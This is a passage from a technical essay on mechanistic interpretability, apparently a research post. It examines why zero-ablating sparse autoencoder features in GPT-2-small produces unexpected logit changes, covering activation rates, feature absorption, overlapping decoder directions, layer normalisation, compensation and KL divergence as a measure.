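The independence assumption makes these figures too high, because activations cluster. A feature that tracks brackets, for example, may stay active until the bracket closes. If a feature with the same 1% rate always activates in runs of five tokens, a run starts on average only once every 500 tokens, and about 10% of 50-token snippets contain part of one. With ten such independent features, about two-thirds of snippets would still contain an activation.

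### How often Udell's features are active

Udell's post directs readers to Neuronpedia, a website with a page for every feature in the SAEs that Joseph Bloom released for GPT-2-small. Bloom (2024) reports in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that each SAE has about 25,000 features, of which 12 to 71 are active on an average token, depending on the layer. The average feature is therefore active on 0.05% to 0.29% of tokens. Most features are probably active less often, since a few common ones raise the average.

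Neuronpedia also gives the share of tokens on which each feature is active, measured on OpenWebText, the collection Udell drew his snippets from. The table shows three features that Udell names, one of his controls, and a bracket feature for comparison. The last two columns are again calculated as if tokens were independent.

| Feature | Apparent role | Active on | Active in 50-token snippets | Active in 128-token snippets |
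|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.953 | completing words that begin with C | 0.060% | 3% | 7% |
| 4.7780 | completing words that begin with C | 0.048% | 2% | 6% |
| 11.667 | statistics and percentages | 1.781% | 59% | 90% |
| A control | cardinal numbers | 0.136% | 7% | 16% |
| 8.20211 | predicting closing brackets | 1.743% | 58% | 89% |

Udell called his snippets short but did not give their length. If snippets are 50 tokens long, feature 3.953 should be active in about nine of every 300, or 3%. In a path of seven features this rare, at least one would be active in about 19% of snippets if the features were independent. They probably aren't, because 3.953 and 4.7780 promote almost the same tokens and so are likely to be active in the same places. The true share could be close to 3%.

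One common feature in a path would change this completely. Feature 11.667 is common enough, but Udell may not have ablated it, because he matched his controls to the paths layer by layer and no control goes beyond layer 10. Feature 8.20211 shows how common a bracket feature can be, but it is not known to belong to his bracket path. Without the activation rates of all the features in a path, we can't tell whether the noise came from most of the snippets or from a handful.

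### Active features whose labels don't fit

The label would have fit some of those snippets, but in others a feature could have been active even though nothing in the text matched its label.

A feature's label can be wrong about when the feature is active. Neuronpedia has two automatically written labels for feature 3.953, one about code in general and one about the programming language C. But the tokens that the feature promotes most include "overed", "URRENT" and "ancel", which complete "Covered", "CURRENT" and "Cancel". For feature 4.7780, Neuronpedia has one label about code and another about the letter C in various contexts, and the second fits the promoted tokens better. Someone who trusted the code labels might expect both features to be inactive on sports reports, but a player's name that the tokenizer had split after the C could activate both.

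In Udell's example, feature 11.667 seems to have been active on text that doesn't match its label. The label mentions statistics and percentages, and "Copyright (C" contains neither. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* shows ablations in one graph raising the feature's activation and ablations in another lowering it. If Udell compared activations after the ReLU, which cannot fall below zero, the feature must have been active before the ablations that lowered it.

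His 2025 follow-up with collaborators, *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits*, contains a similar case. It estimates one feature's influence on another by multiplying the first feature's activation by a derivative, so an inactive feature always scores zero. A feature labelled "casual exclamations" was among the strongest influences on a closing-bracket feature in "Copyright (C" and on a question feature in "To be or not to be, that is the". The "casual exclamations" feature must therefore have been active in both texts, although neither contains a casual exclamation.

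Some features are active in almost every snippet of text. Bloom calls a feature dense if it is active on more than one token in 100 or, by a stricter definition, more than one in 10. A feature at the second threshold would be active in over 99% of 50-token snippets. Dense features help an SAE rebuild the residual stream, but Bloom found them generally uninterpretable, with exceptions such as a feature for tokens that begin with a space. These SAEs have very few dense features, but Udell selected features for their strong effects on one prompt, so a dense feature that is strongly active on most text could have been selected, though it is unknown whether any was.

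Bloom's SAEs use a plain ReLU, so a feature counts as active at any activation above zero, even 0.01. A commenter on Bloom's post noted that the features that activate most weakly on a text usually don't make sense for it, and wondered whether they are noise or matter in ways nobody understands.

Two small experiments in the same discussion give a mixed answer. In one, researchers used an SAE with about 50 active features, kept only the ten strongest on each prompt and zeroed the rest. This worked better on their task than an SAE trained to have about ten active features, which suggests that the task didn't require the weaker features. The other experiment measured how many of the strongest features an attention head needed to attend to the right name. Three were enough to pick "Mary" over "John", but more were needed to pick "Mary" over "Martha". Weak features may therefore carry fine distinctions,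 and ablating one could change the output in a way that someone reading its label would not expect.

### The first token and long snippets

In GPT-2-small, as in many transformers, the residual stream becomes many times larger at the first token than at later ones, and attention heads often attend to the first token when nothing else is relevant. A larger vector can produce larger pre-activations, so a feature might be strongly active at the first token for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Ablating the feature would then affect every later token that attends to the first.

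Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the residual stream at the first position depends only on the first token. Udell began at least two of his test prompts with the marker that separates documents in GPT-2's training data. If he did the same with the random snippets, a feature that is active on that opening marker would be active in all of them.

The rates in the table nearly rule out the first-token explanation for the rare features. Neuronpedia used texts of 128 tokens, so a feature that was active on every first token would have a rate of at least 1/128, or 0.78%. Feature 3.953, with a rate of 0.060%, can be active on the first token of at most 8% of those texts, and 4.7780 on at most 6%. This assumes that Neuronpedia included first tokens in its count. For more common features, such as 11.667, the explanation is still untested.

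Snippets longer than 128 tokens could cause a different problem. Bloom trained the SAEs on 128-token texts, and users who tried longer ones found that the reconstructions became much worse after token 128. One commenter said this was probably because GPT-2 adds a separately learned vector for each position, and the SAEs had not been trained on the later ones. Features might then become active because of a token's position, though the users measured only reconstruction quality. Udell described his snippets as short, which makes this explanation less likely.

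### When the concept is present but the feature is inactive

A feature can also be inactive on text that clearly matches its label. Ablating the feature on that text has no effect, even if the model is using the concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its known examples. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples, each consisting of the activating token and ten tokens on either side. The model wrote ten similar texts, and they counted how many activated the feature. They left out the feature's label because an inaccurate one would have led to unsuitable texts and made the feature look less sensitive than it was.

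One study sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Most of the remaining 2,061 features had high sensitivity, and 1,347 of the 2,061 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. But 82 of those 1,347 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

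These results might only mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues took 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate highly interpretable features, mixed them with real examples and texts written for other features, and asked people to rate them without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of these 62 texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. They judged one of the 62 "unrelated".

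The problem affected only about 6% of the interpretable features at the 50% mark. The share among all features could be quite different, because the exclusions removed almost four-fifths of the sample and probably favoured simple features. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

The exclusions also matter for Udell's test. If shortening a text can make a feature inactive, a feature that is active in a full document may be inactive in a snippet cut from it, so its activations have to be measured on the snippet itself.

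### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words. The correct answer is known for every token, so they could tell exactly where a feature should have been active.

In a layer 3 SAE, they found a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", was active instead. To see whether that feature also carried the information about the first letter, they trained a linear classifier to recognise words beginning with S and compared its direction with the features' decoder directions. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the classifier's direction as the general feature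 was, but its activation was about five times as large. With illustrative activations of 10 and 50, the two contribute the same amount along that direction:

```
general S feature, on a typical S-word:  10 × 0.60 = 6
"short" feature, on "short":             50 × 0.12 = 6
```

Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the feature's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect, so the original effect came from the S component.

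The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages absorption. Without absorption, "short" would activate two features, one for the word and one for its first letter. If the word's feature also represents the first letter, only that feature has to be active.

Zeroing the general S feature at "short" has no effect, which could wrongly suggest that the model isn't using the first letter there. The "short" feature also contributes spelling information, although its label omits this. Zeroing it therefore damages spelling, which could look like crosstalk between unrelated features.

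### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by looking for words on which the classifier correctly detected the first letter but every feature for that letter was inactive. They then estimated the effect of ablating each active feature. They counted a case as absorption if the feature with the largest effect was at least slightly aligned with the classifier's direction and its effect was clearly larger than that of any other feature. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. They think their method probably underestimates the rate. The method doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the final position and ablation at the word itself has little effect.

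SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, uses a projection method instead. It splits the residual stream's component along the concept's direction into each feature's contribution, then checks whether a single feature other than the main one dominates. This shows which feature carries the concept, but not whether the model uses it.

In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák argues that the two methods disagree on concepts other than spelling. The projection method gave an absorption rate of 12% for whether a word is capitalized, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation method found no cases among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none among 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The larger model was 91% accurate at the task, so the lack of cases is not explained by an inability to do it. At the same layer, the ablation method did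 find absorption for spelling, at a rate of 4.5%.

Dvořák concludes that the projection method overstates absorption here. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It covers one well-tested property in one family of models, and the 12% rests on 130 tokens, with a confidence interval that slightly overlaps the one for random directions. His suggested explanation is that the SAE spreads capitalization over several features, which the ablation method would miss because it only counts cases where a single feature stands out. A rate of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the main capitalization feature is active on every capitalized word.

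### Labels and activations

Whether a feature's label applies and whether its activation is above zero are thus separate questions. Only the second determines whether zero-ablation can have an effect:

| | Feature active at this token or an earlier one | Feature inactive at this token and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Label applies** | The output can change, as expected | No change, even if the model uses the concept, as with "short" |
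| **Label does not apply** | The output can change unexpectedly, as it might with 11.667 on "Copyright (C" | No change |

Udell's "off-distribution contexts" and RogerDearnaley's contexts where a feature "doesn't apply" both correspond to the bottom row. Before treating the noise as crosstalk, one would have to rule out two simpler explanations: that the label applied to some of the snippets, or described the feature too narrowly.

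## How overlapping directions affect other features and the output

Zero-ablating an active feature subtracts one vector, f_i d_i, from the residual stream. This changes the stream's component along every direction that is not at right angles to d_i. GPT-2-small's stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but Neuronpedia lists 24,576 features for one of Bloom's SAEs, or 32 per dimension. Some of their decoder directions must overlap, so ablating one feature can change the value a later layer reads along another feature's direction.

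### How much overlap is unavoidable

Two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a third must overlap with at least one of them. Spacing the three 120 degrees apart gives every pair a cosine of −0.5, and no arrangement has a smaller average squared cosine.

The Welch bound gives this minimum for any number of directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, apply it to SAE decoders. For n directions of length 1 in D dimensions, it can be written as:

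```
average squared cosine between different directions ≥ (n − D) / (D (n − 1))
```

To derive the bound, take the D principal axes of the set of directions, which are perpendicular to one another. For each axis, add up the squared components of all n directions along it. Every direction has length 1, so the D totals sum to n. The sum of the squares of these totals equals the sum of the squared cosines over all n² ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself. This sum is smallest when every total is n/D, which gives n²/D. Subtracting the self-pairs' contribution of n and dividing by the remaining n(n − 1) pairs gives the bound.

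For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.25, and its square root is the 0.5 found above. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.00126, so the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.0355. Directions chosen at random would have a root-mean-square cosine of 1/√768, or 0.0361, so by this measure even the best arrangement has only slightly less overlap than a random one.

The largest overlap can't be below 0.0355 either, and it is that small only if all pairs overlap equally. According to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, this is possible for at most D(D + 1)/2 directions in D dimensions, which is 295,296 for GPT-2-small, and staying under that limit doesn't guarantee that such an arrangement exists. The largest overlap is much higher for random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for SAEs, calculates that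 with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15.

Feature directions can overlap less in wider models. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and for an SAE with 65,536 features, the minimum root-mean-square cosine between feature directions falls to about 0.020. Adding features affects this minimum less than changing the model's width does, because once features far outnumber dimensions, the minimum is already just below its upper limit of 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions.

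### What an inactive feature's direction picks up

Suppose 50 features are active in GPT-2-small, each with strength 3, and all overlaps have the minimum size of 0.0355. These numbers are close to real averages. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports about 50 active features per token at layer 6, and their activations sum to 136, or about 2.7 each. Now take a feature that is inactive and measure how far the stream extends along its direction:

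```
length of the whole vector:               3 × √50      ≈ 21
contribution of one active feature:       3 × 0.0355   ≈ 0.11
all 50, with random signs:                0.11 × √50   ≈ 0.75
all 50, if every sign were the same:      0.11 × 50    ≈ 5.3
```

With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.75. None of this remainder comes from the inactive feature, so zero-ablating the feature leaves it in place, whereas removing the feature's direction would delete it.

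The encoder has to keep such a feature off. If the feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction and its constant in b_enc is −1, its pre-activation is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which ReLU turns into zero. But 0.75 is only a typical value. If the leftovers follow a bell curve with that spread, some inactive features will exceed any given threshold, and some active ones will fall below it:

| Threshold | Inactive features wrongly switched on | Active features wrongly switched off |
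|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,300 | fewer than 1 |
| 2 | about 100 | about 5 |
| 3 | about 1 | about 25 |

No threshold works well here, so an encoder this simple could not handle 50 randomly chosen features. Trained SAEs presumably can, because text doesn't activate features at random. Training can tilt an encoder row away from the direction of an overlapping feature that is often active, as in the earlier two-feature example, where feature 1's activation was exactly zero despite an overlap of 0.6.

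Ablating one of the 50 active features changes the reading along a typical other direction by 0.11, about a seventh of the interference already there. A later layer that works despite the usual interference should also work despite this change. But the change is spread across 24,575 other directions. The sum of the squared changes along them is at least 31 times the squared change along the ablated feature's own direction, because the average squared overlap is at least 0.00126.

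A theorem by Miller and colleagues gives an upper limit on the average squared difference between the output after an ideal intervention, which affects only the chosen feature, and the output after a real one. Part of this limit is present even without an intervention. The part added by the intervention grows with the square of the intervention's size and with (n − 1) times the average squared overlap, the same quantity that must be at least 31 for Bloom's SAEs.

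The theorem assumes that the model reads each feature by taking a dot product with its direction, without any threshold, so it describes what could happen if nothing filtered out the interference. Even in that case, it gives only an upper bound on the difference, and the actual difference in the paper's numerical test was well below that bound.

### Toy models of superposition

The idea that a threshold filters interference comes from a small network that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. It compresses a long list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list. If w_i is the direction for feature i, the network's estimate of that feature is:

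```
estimate of f_i = ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + sum over other features of (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )
```

The first term is the signal and the second is interference from the other active features. If b_i is negative, it can push small interference below zero, where ReLU removes it. A network can also place two features in opposite directions, so that each gives the other only negative interference, which ReLU removes.

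Liu, Liu and Gore found that when a version of this network stored all features with overlapping directions, its error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because the squared overlaps shrink at that rate. They found the same pattern in four families of language models. GPT-2-small should therefore have more interference than a wider model, other things being equal.

Unlike these toy features, which usually occur independently of one another, some words tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often occurred together got overlapping directions. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". The directions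 for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

Prieto and colleagues call this kind of interference constructive and show that it lets a network store correlated features with smaller weights. The clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but became clear again when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, which may be one reason their features cluster too.

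If "December" normally adds to the reading for "Christmas", removing "December" weakens that reading, even though "Christmas" has its own direction. A later layer trained with the extra amount present would then receive too little. This is an inference from the work of Prieto and colleagues, who didn't ablate any features.

### Overlap in trained SAEs

Most pairs of features in real SAEs overlap only slightly more than random directions would. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the cosine similarities between features with those between random directions, using SAEs trained on all of a model's layers at once. The similarities between features were slightly higher overall and included more large values, but very few pairs were close to parallel.

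Features with larger overlaps tend to be related. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, identified the 36 features nearest to a feature for historical disasters across three SAEs. All 36 concerned wars, pandemics and similar events. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) grouped 65,536 features of a Mistral 7B SAE by cosine similarity and found about 2,700 clusters, including one for the days of the week.

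*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how much the directions in such clusters overlap by counting the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation within each cluster. The median cluster had 2.18 directions per dimension in a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 in a Mistral 7B SAE. Even perpendicular directions would give a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.5, because the count leaves out a fifth of the variation, so the overlap is clear in GPT-2 but modest in Mistral.

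Overlap also depends on the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examined 22 features for words beginning with "a" or with two-letter combinations such as "ac". Their median cosine was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active features per token, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Some of the overlap may come from training the SAE with the wrong number of active features per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data for which the true features were known. When an SAE had too many or too few active features per token, each of its directions mixed several true features, and the directions overlapped more than with the right number. A large cosine between two SAE features may therefore mean that the SAE mixed them, even if the language model represents them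 separately.

Crosstalk from a large overlap shouldn't look random. If an active feature has strength 3 and a related feature has an overlap of 0.5 with it, ablating the first changes the reading along the second by 1.5, which is 14 times the typical change of 0.11. The largest side effects should therefore be on related words, which a researcher might well recognise. The many tiny overlaps are more likely to cause effects with no visible pattern.

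However, cosines are not enough to determine which features affect each other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can each have a low cosine with a feature in a later layer and still activate it together. Ablating either one could then deactivate it.

### Layer normalisation

Even perpendicular features affect one another through layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of its input vector's 768 entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every vector the same length. It then rescales and shifts each entry by learned constants.

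In the example with 50 active features of strength 3, suppose all the directions are perpendicular. The vector's length is 3 × √50, or 21.2. Ablating one feature shortens it to 3 × √49, or 21.0. Layer normalisation brings both vectors to the same length, so the remaining 49 features end up larger than before:

```
√50 / √49 ≈ 1.010, an increase of about 1%
```

This 1% increase applies to everything else in the vector, even what is unrelated to the ablated feature. If the increase lasts until the unembedding and later layers change nothing else, the gaps between logits also grow by about 1%, ignoring the learned shifts. If one token's logit was 5 above another's, the gap would become 5.05, which raises the first token's odds against the second by about 5%.

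The increase is larger if the ablated feature is much stronger than the others. If one feature has strength 15 and the other 49 have strength 3, ablating the strong one reduces the length from 25.8 to 21.0, and the others grow by 23%. This would happen even if the decoder directions were perpendicular, so a researcher who finds small, widespread changes in the logits can't assume that overlap caused them.

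### Thresholds in later layers

Attention and MLP layers can reduce a change or magnify it, depending on how close they are to a tipping point.

An attention head gives a score to each position it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose only two positions matter and an ablation lowers the leading position's score by 0.1. If that position led by 6, its weight falls from 99.75% to 99.73%, and the head copies almost the same information as before. If it led by 0.1, its weight falls from 52.5% to 50%, a change about a hundred times larger.

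MLP neurons work in a similar way. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. At an input of −3, a neuron's output is very close to zero, and raising the input by 0.1 changes the output by only about 0.001. At an input of 1, the same increase changes the output by about 0.11. A small change in input therefore has much less effect on the output of a neuron that is clearly off than on one that is on.

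Unlike the ReLU or JumpReLU in an SAE, GELU and softmax have no range of inputs where the output is exactly constant. So a small change to the residual stream will usually change the logits, though the effect may be far too small to matter.

### Compensation after ablation

Later layers can also make up for part of what an ablation removes. Suppose an early feature raises the logit for a closing bracket, and a later MLP neuron also raises it, but only when the residual stream contains little evidence for a bracket. The neuron normally stays off. If someone ablates the feature, the neuron turns on and restores part of the lost increase in the logit.

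A neuron that reduces strong predictions can have the same effect. If it normally lowers the bracket's logit when the evidence is strong, ablating the feature weakens the neuron's output, so the logit falls by less than the feature had contributed. Layer normalisation also limits the fall when other features support the same token, because it scales those features up after the ablation.

To measure compensation, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once normally and once with all later layers held at their outputs from the unablated run. Suppose the bracket's logit falls by 2.0 with the later layers held fixed but by only 0.7 in the normal run. The later layers have then made up for 1.3 of the drop. In other cases, they might make the drop larger.

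Compensation can make a feature look less important than it normally is. It can also create new side effects, because the neuron that switches on adds its whole output to the residual stream, including parts unrelated to brackets. Measuring only the bracket's logit could therefore understate the ablation's effect on other tokens.

### Pushing along the direction of an inactive feature

Ablating an inactive feature doesn't change the residual stream, so it can't show how sensitive the model is to that feature's direction. To test this sensitivity, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added such directions to the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2-small. For each text, they chose an SAE feature that was active in other texts but nowhere in this one, and added its direction at every token, varying the length of the added vector from 0 to 101. For comparison,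 two ordinary activations at that layer were about 82 apart on average.

They did this on about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText and used KL divergence to compare the model's predictions before and after. KL divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Any large enough push will change the output, so the results mean little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

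| Baseline direction | How it is made | Subtracts part of the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | a random direction, all equally likely | no |
| Cov-random difference | from the original activation towards a random vector with realistic statistics | yes |
| Real difference | from the original activation towards one from another text | yes |
| Cov-random mixture | from one random vector with realistic statistics to another | no |
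| Real mixture | from one activation in other text to another | no |

"Realistic statistics" means the random vectors have the same mean and covariance as real activations, so both vary most in the same directions.

In earlier work with the two "difference" baselines, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards a real one than towards a random one. They took this as evidence that a model responds more strongly to directions that carry features. But moving towards any target also removes part of the original activation, so it is partly an ablation. Lee and Heimersheim found that the "difference" directions changed the output more than the "mixture" directions, which don't systematically remove part of the activation. Real and random mixtures had nearly the same effect, so the earlier result was probably due in part to this removal.

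The new baselines also weakened earlier evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee had reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the output much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this for isotropic random directions, but the difference mostly disappeared when they used the mixtures. At layer 6 the two effects were nearly equal, although the match varied between layers.

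Pushing along an inactive SAE feature always changed the output more than pushing in an isotropic random direction. This is weak evidence that SAE directions are special, because an isotropic direction lies mostly where real activations hardly vary, and later layers may respond little to changes there. Compared with the cov-random mixture, the effect was larger for some SAEs and smaller for others. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had stronger effects.

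In a longer blog version, signed Daniel (2024), Lee reports that pushing activations along active features generally gave the same pattern. He also suggests that features of sparser SAEs may align better with the directions in which activations vary most. If so, the features' stronger effect wouldn't show that the model uses them as separate units.

### Plateaus and error correction

A model that stores overlapping features would benefit from reducing the interference between them. Activation plateaus may be a sign that a model does this. A plateau is a region around an activation where small changes to the activation have little effect on later layers.

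KL divergence is a poor tool for finding plateaus because it grows with the square of small changes, so its curve starts out flat even in a model without error correction. The distance between the two runs' activations at a late layer is more informative. Lee's blog version reports that for short pushes, this distance grows in proportion to the length of the push. So small changes do reach that layer, and a plateau is better described as a gentle slope than as a flat region.

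In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used this distance to look for plateaus in GPT-2-small. They moved the layer 1 activation of the last token in short web texts towards various targets, in steps of 0.5, and recorded the distance after the final layer. The distance typically rose slowly at first and then sharply.

The table gives the average length of the push at which the rise was steepest. The two synthetic targets are sums of SAE directions. To build the "structured" targets, Giglemiani and colleagues replaced the strongest feature with one that was active about as often. They then replaced each of the other features with one that overlapped with the new strongest feature about as much as its predecessor had with the old one.

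| Target | Length at the steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Activation from another text | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, structured | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, matched only for how often features are active | 24.8 |
| Random vector with realistic statistics | 26.2 |

All four kinds of push subtract part of the original activation, so the problem with the older baselines affects them all, though not necessarily equally. The distance to the target also varies, which explains some of the gap between the two synthetic versions. Still, GPT-2's response seems to depend on the overlaps between active features, since a sum of SAE directions behaves more like a real activation when the overlaps are realistic.

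Giglemiani and colleagues then pushed real, random and synthetic activations in random directions. Plateaus were clearest around the real activations and weaker around the other two kinds. One possible explanation is that the model corrects small errors around the kinds of activation that occurred in training. Ablation makes an activation slightly different from those, so the model might correct errors around it less well, but they didn't test this.

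In 2026, researchers looked for directions that such a mechanism would not suppress. They reasoned that a model that suppresses interference should damp a push in a random direction, which adds only a little noise to many features, but respond to a push along one of its own features. They built each "contrastive" direction from 30 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as English versus Mandarin, male versus female, or Python versus Haskell code. They subtracted the average activation for one version from the average for the other.

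In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, contrastive directions changed the late layers at much smaller angles than random directions did. SAE features mostly behaved like random directions, whether or not they were active on the prompt. The random directions were differences between activations from unrelated texts, which Lee and Heimersheim had recommended as a fairer baseline. The pattern was the same for KL divergence and at a later layer, although the plateaus there were weaker.

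This counts against the idea that a typical SAE direction matches a unit the model uses. But a contrastive direction isn't necessarily such a unit either. Switching from English to Mandarin probably changes many features at once in a consistent way, and a model might respond strongly to that combination without having a single feature for it. The experiment also covered only three contrasts.

Plateaus are also not proof that the model has a special mechanism for correcting errors. Attention heads that put most of their attention on one token, and neurons whose inputs are far below the activation threshold, would damp small changes however they came to be in that state. The researchers list this as an open question.

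### How far damping can offset overlap

Damping is probably less effective against an ablation than against a random push, because an ablation removes something the model put into the stream, and GPT-2 seems to be more sensitive to such removals. Giglemiani and colleagues cite a finding by Jack Lindsey that ablating an SAE feature harmed a model's performance much more than doubling the feature's activation, although the two change the stream by the same amount in opposite directions. Compensation and error correction together evidently did not fully offset the ablation.

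But much of that loss may be the feature's intended effect, and later layers could reduce the crosstalk. In Bloom's layer 1 SAE, the average active feature has a strength of about 2.8, so ablating it moves the residual stream by that amount, about a seventh of the distance at which Giglemiani and colleagues saw the steepest rise. Ablating an average feature should therefore have small but nonzero side effects.

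The strongest features may be much stronger than the average. In the example with 50 equal features, two vectors that share no features would be 30 apart, but Lee and Heimersheim measured a distance of 82 between real activations at layer 6. Some of this difference may come from first tokens, whose vectors are unusually long. The rest suggests that real activations contain a few very strong features, or features that point in similar directions. Ablating one of the strongest features could be enough to move the stream beyond the plateau, and layer normalisation would then enlarge everything else by far more than 1%.

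Damping also bears on RogerDearnaley's concern, in a comment on *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, that noise would build up as a developer ablated more circuits. Ablating ten perpendicular features of strength 3, all active at the same token and layer, moves the stream by 3 × √10, or about 9.5. If their directions are nearly parallel, the total is close to 30. The smaller change might have only a gradual effect, while the larger one could cause a sudden jump. The noise may therefore depend less on how many features are ablated than on the size of their combined change at a given token.

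## What averaging over many passes shows and hides

Udell presumably kept the sign of each logit change when he averaged the changes over his random snippets. What such an average can reveal depends on how many passes it includes, how many tokens one examines, and whether the ablation has the same effect across texts.

### Three summaries of the same ablation

Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on two snippets, and the logit for "the" rises by 1 on the first and falls by 1 on the second. The signed mean effect is 0, but the mean absolute change is 1. Averaging the KL divergence over passes also avoids this cancellation, because KL divergence is never negative.

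Increases and decreases do cancel in practice. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and recorded the probability of the token the model had ranked first. Ablation raised that probability in 46% of the measurements, and the median signed change was close to zero. The signed change had a correlation of only 0.02 with how strongly a feature's direction feeds directly into the logits, while the absolute change had a correlation of 0.23.

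The absolute change and KL have a different weakness. Their averages don't shrink to zero with more data. If a token's logit changes are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the mean absolute change is about 0.4, whether one averages 400 passes or 4 million. A positive average therefore shows only that the ablation had some effect. Judging whether the effect is large requires a baseline, such as the same measurement for other features with similar activations.

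### KL as half a variance

Let p_i be the probability of token i before the ablation and δ_i the change in its logit. The new probability is p_i exp(δ_i), divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. KL is the average of ln(old probability / new probability), weighted by the old probabilities, which gives:

```
KL = ln( sum of p_i exp(δ_i) ) − sum of p_i δ_i
```

For small changes, exp(δ) is about 1 + δ + δ²/2, and ln(1 + u) is about u − u²/2. Write m for the weighted mean of the changes and s for the weighted mean of their squares:

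```
KL ≈ ln(1 + m + s/2) − m
   ≈ (m + s/2 − m²/2) − m
   = (s − m²) / 2
```

The quantity s − m² is the variance of the logit change over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, so KL is about half that variance. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the same result in matrix form. *JuDi* (2026) derives it with the two distributions in the opposite order, so the order of the two runs in the KL makes little difference for small changes.

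Adding the same amount to every logit changes their mean but not their variance, and leaves the KL divergence at zero. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves this for the matrix version. An average of raw logit changes still includes the shift.

KL also depends on how likely the affected tokens are. If a token with a probability of 50% gains 0.2 logits and no other logit changes, KL is 0.005. If the token's probability is 0.1%, KL is 0.00002. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and in most contexts nearly all of them have tiny probabilities. A chart of average logit changes gives these tokens the same weight as the few plausible ones, so some of Udell's noise may have been in tokens that the model would almost never predict. But KL is a poor measure for a researcher who is worried about one rare token. A gain of 2 logits makes a token with a probability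 of 1 in 10,000 about seven times as likely, but KL is only about 0.0004.

The approximation fails for large changes. If a token with a probability of 10% gains 2.5 logits, half the variance is 0.28, but the true KL divergence is 0.50.

KL grows with the square of small changes, which makes it hard to compare features with different activation strengths. Noël compared the most rarely active tenth of the features in a trained SAE with features of similar frequency in an untrained, random one. The typical ratio of the trained features' raw KL to the random features' was 0.68. Dividing KL by the length of the vector that each ablation subtracts reversed the result, raising the ratio to 1.69. Both results were statistically significant.

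Dividing KL by the length of the edit may not fully correct for edit size. If the edits are small enough for the approximation to hold, KL is proportional to the squared length, so larger edits still tend to score higher after the division. One could divide by the squared length instead, or match the features on length before comparing them.

### How much noise to expect

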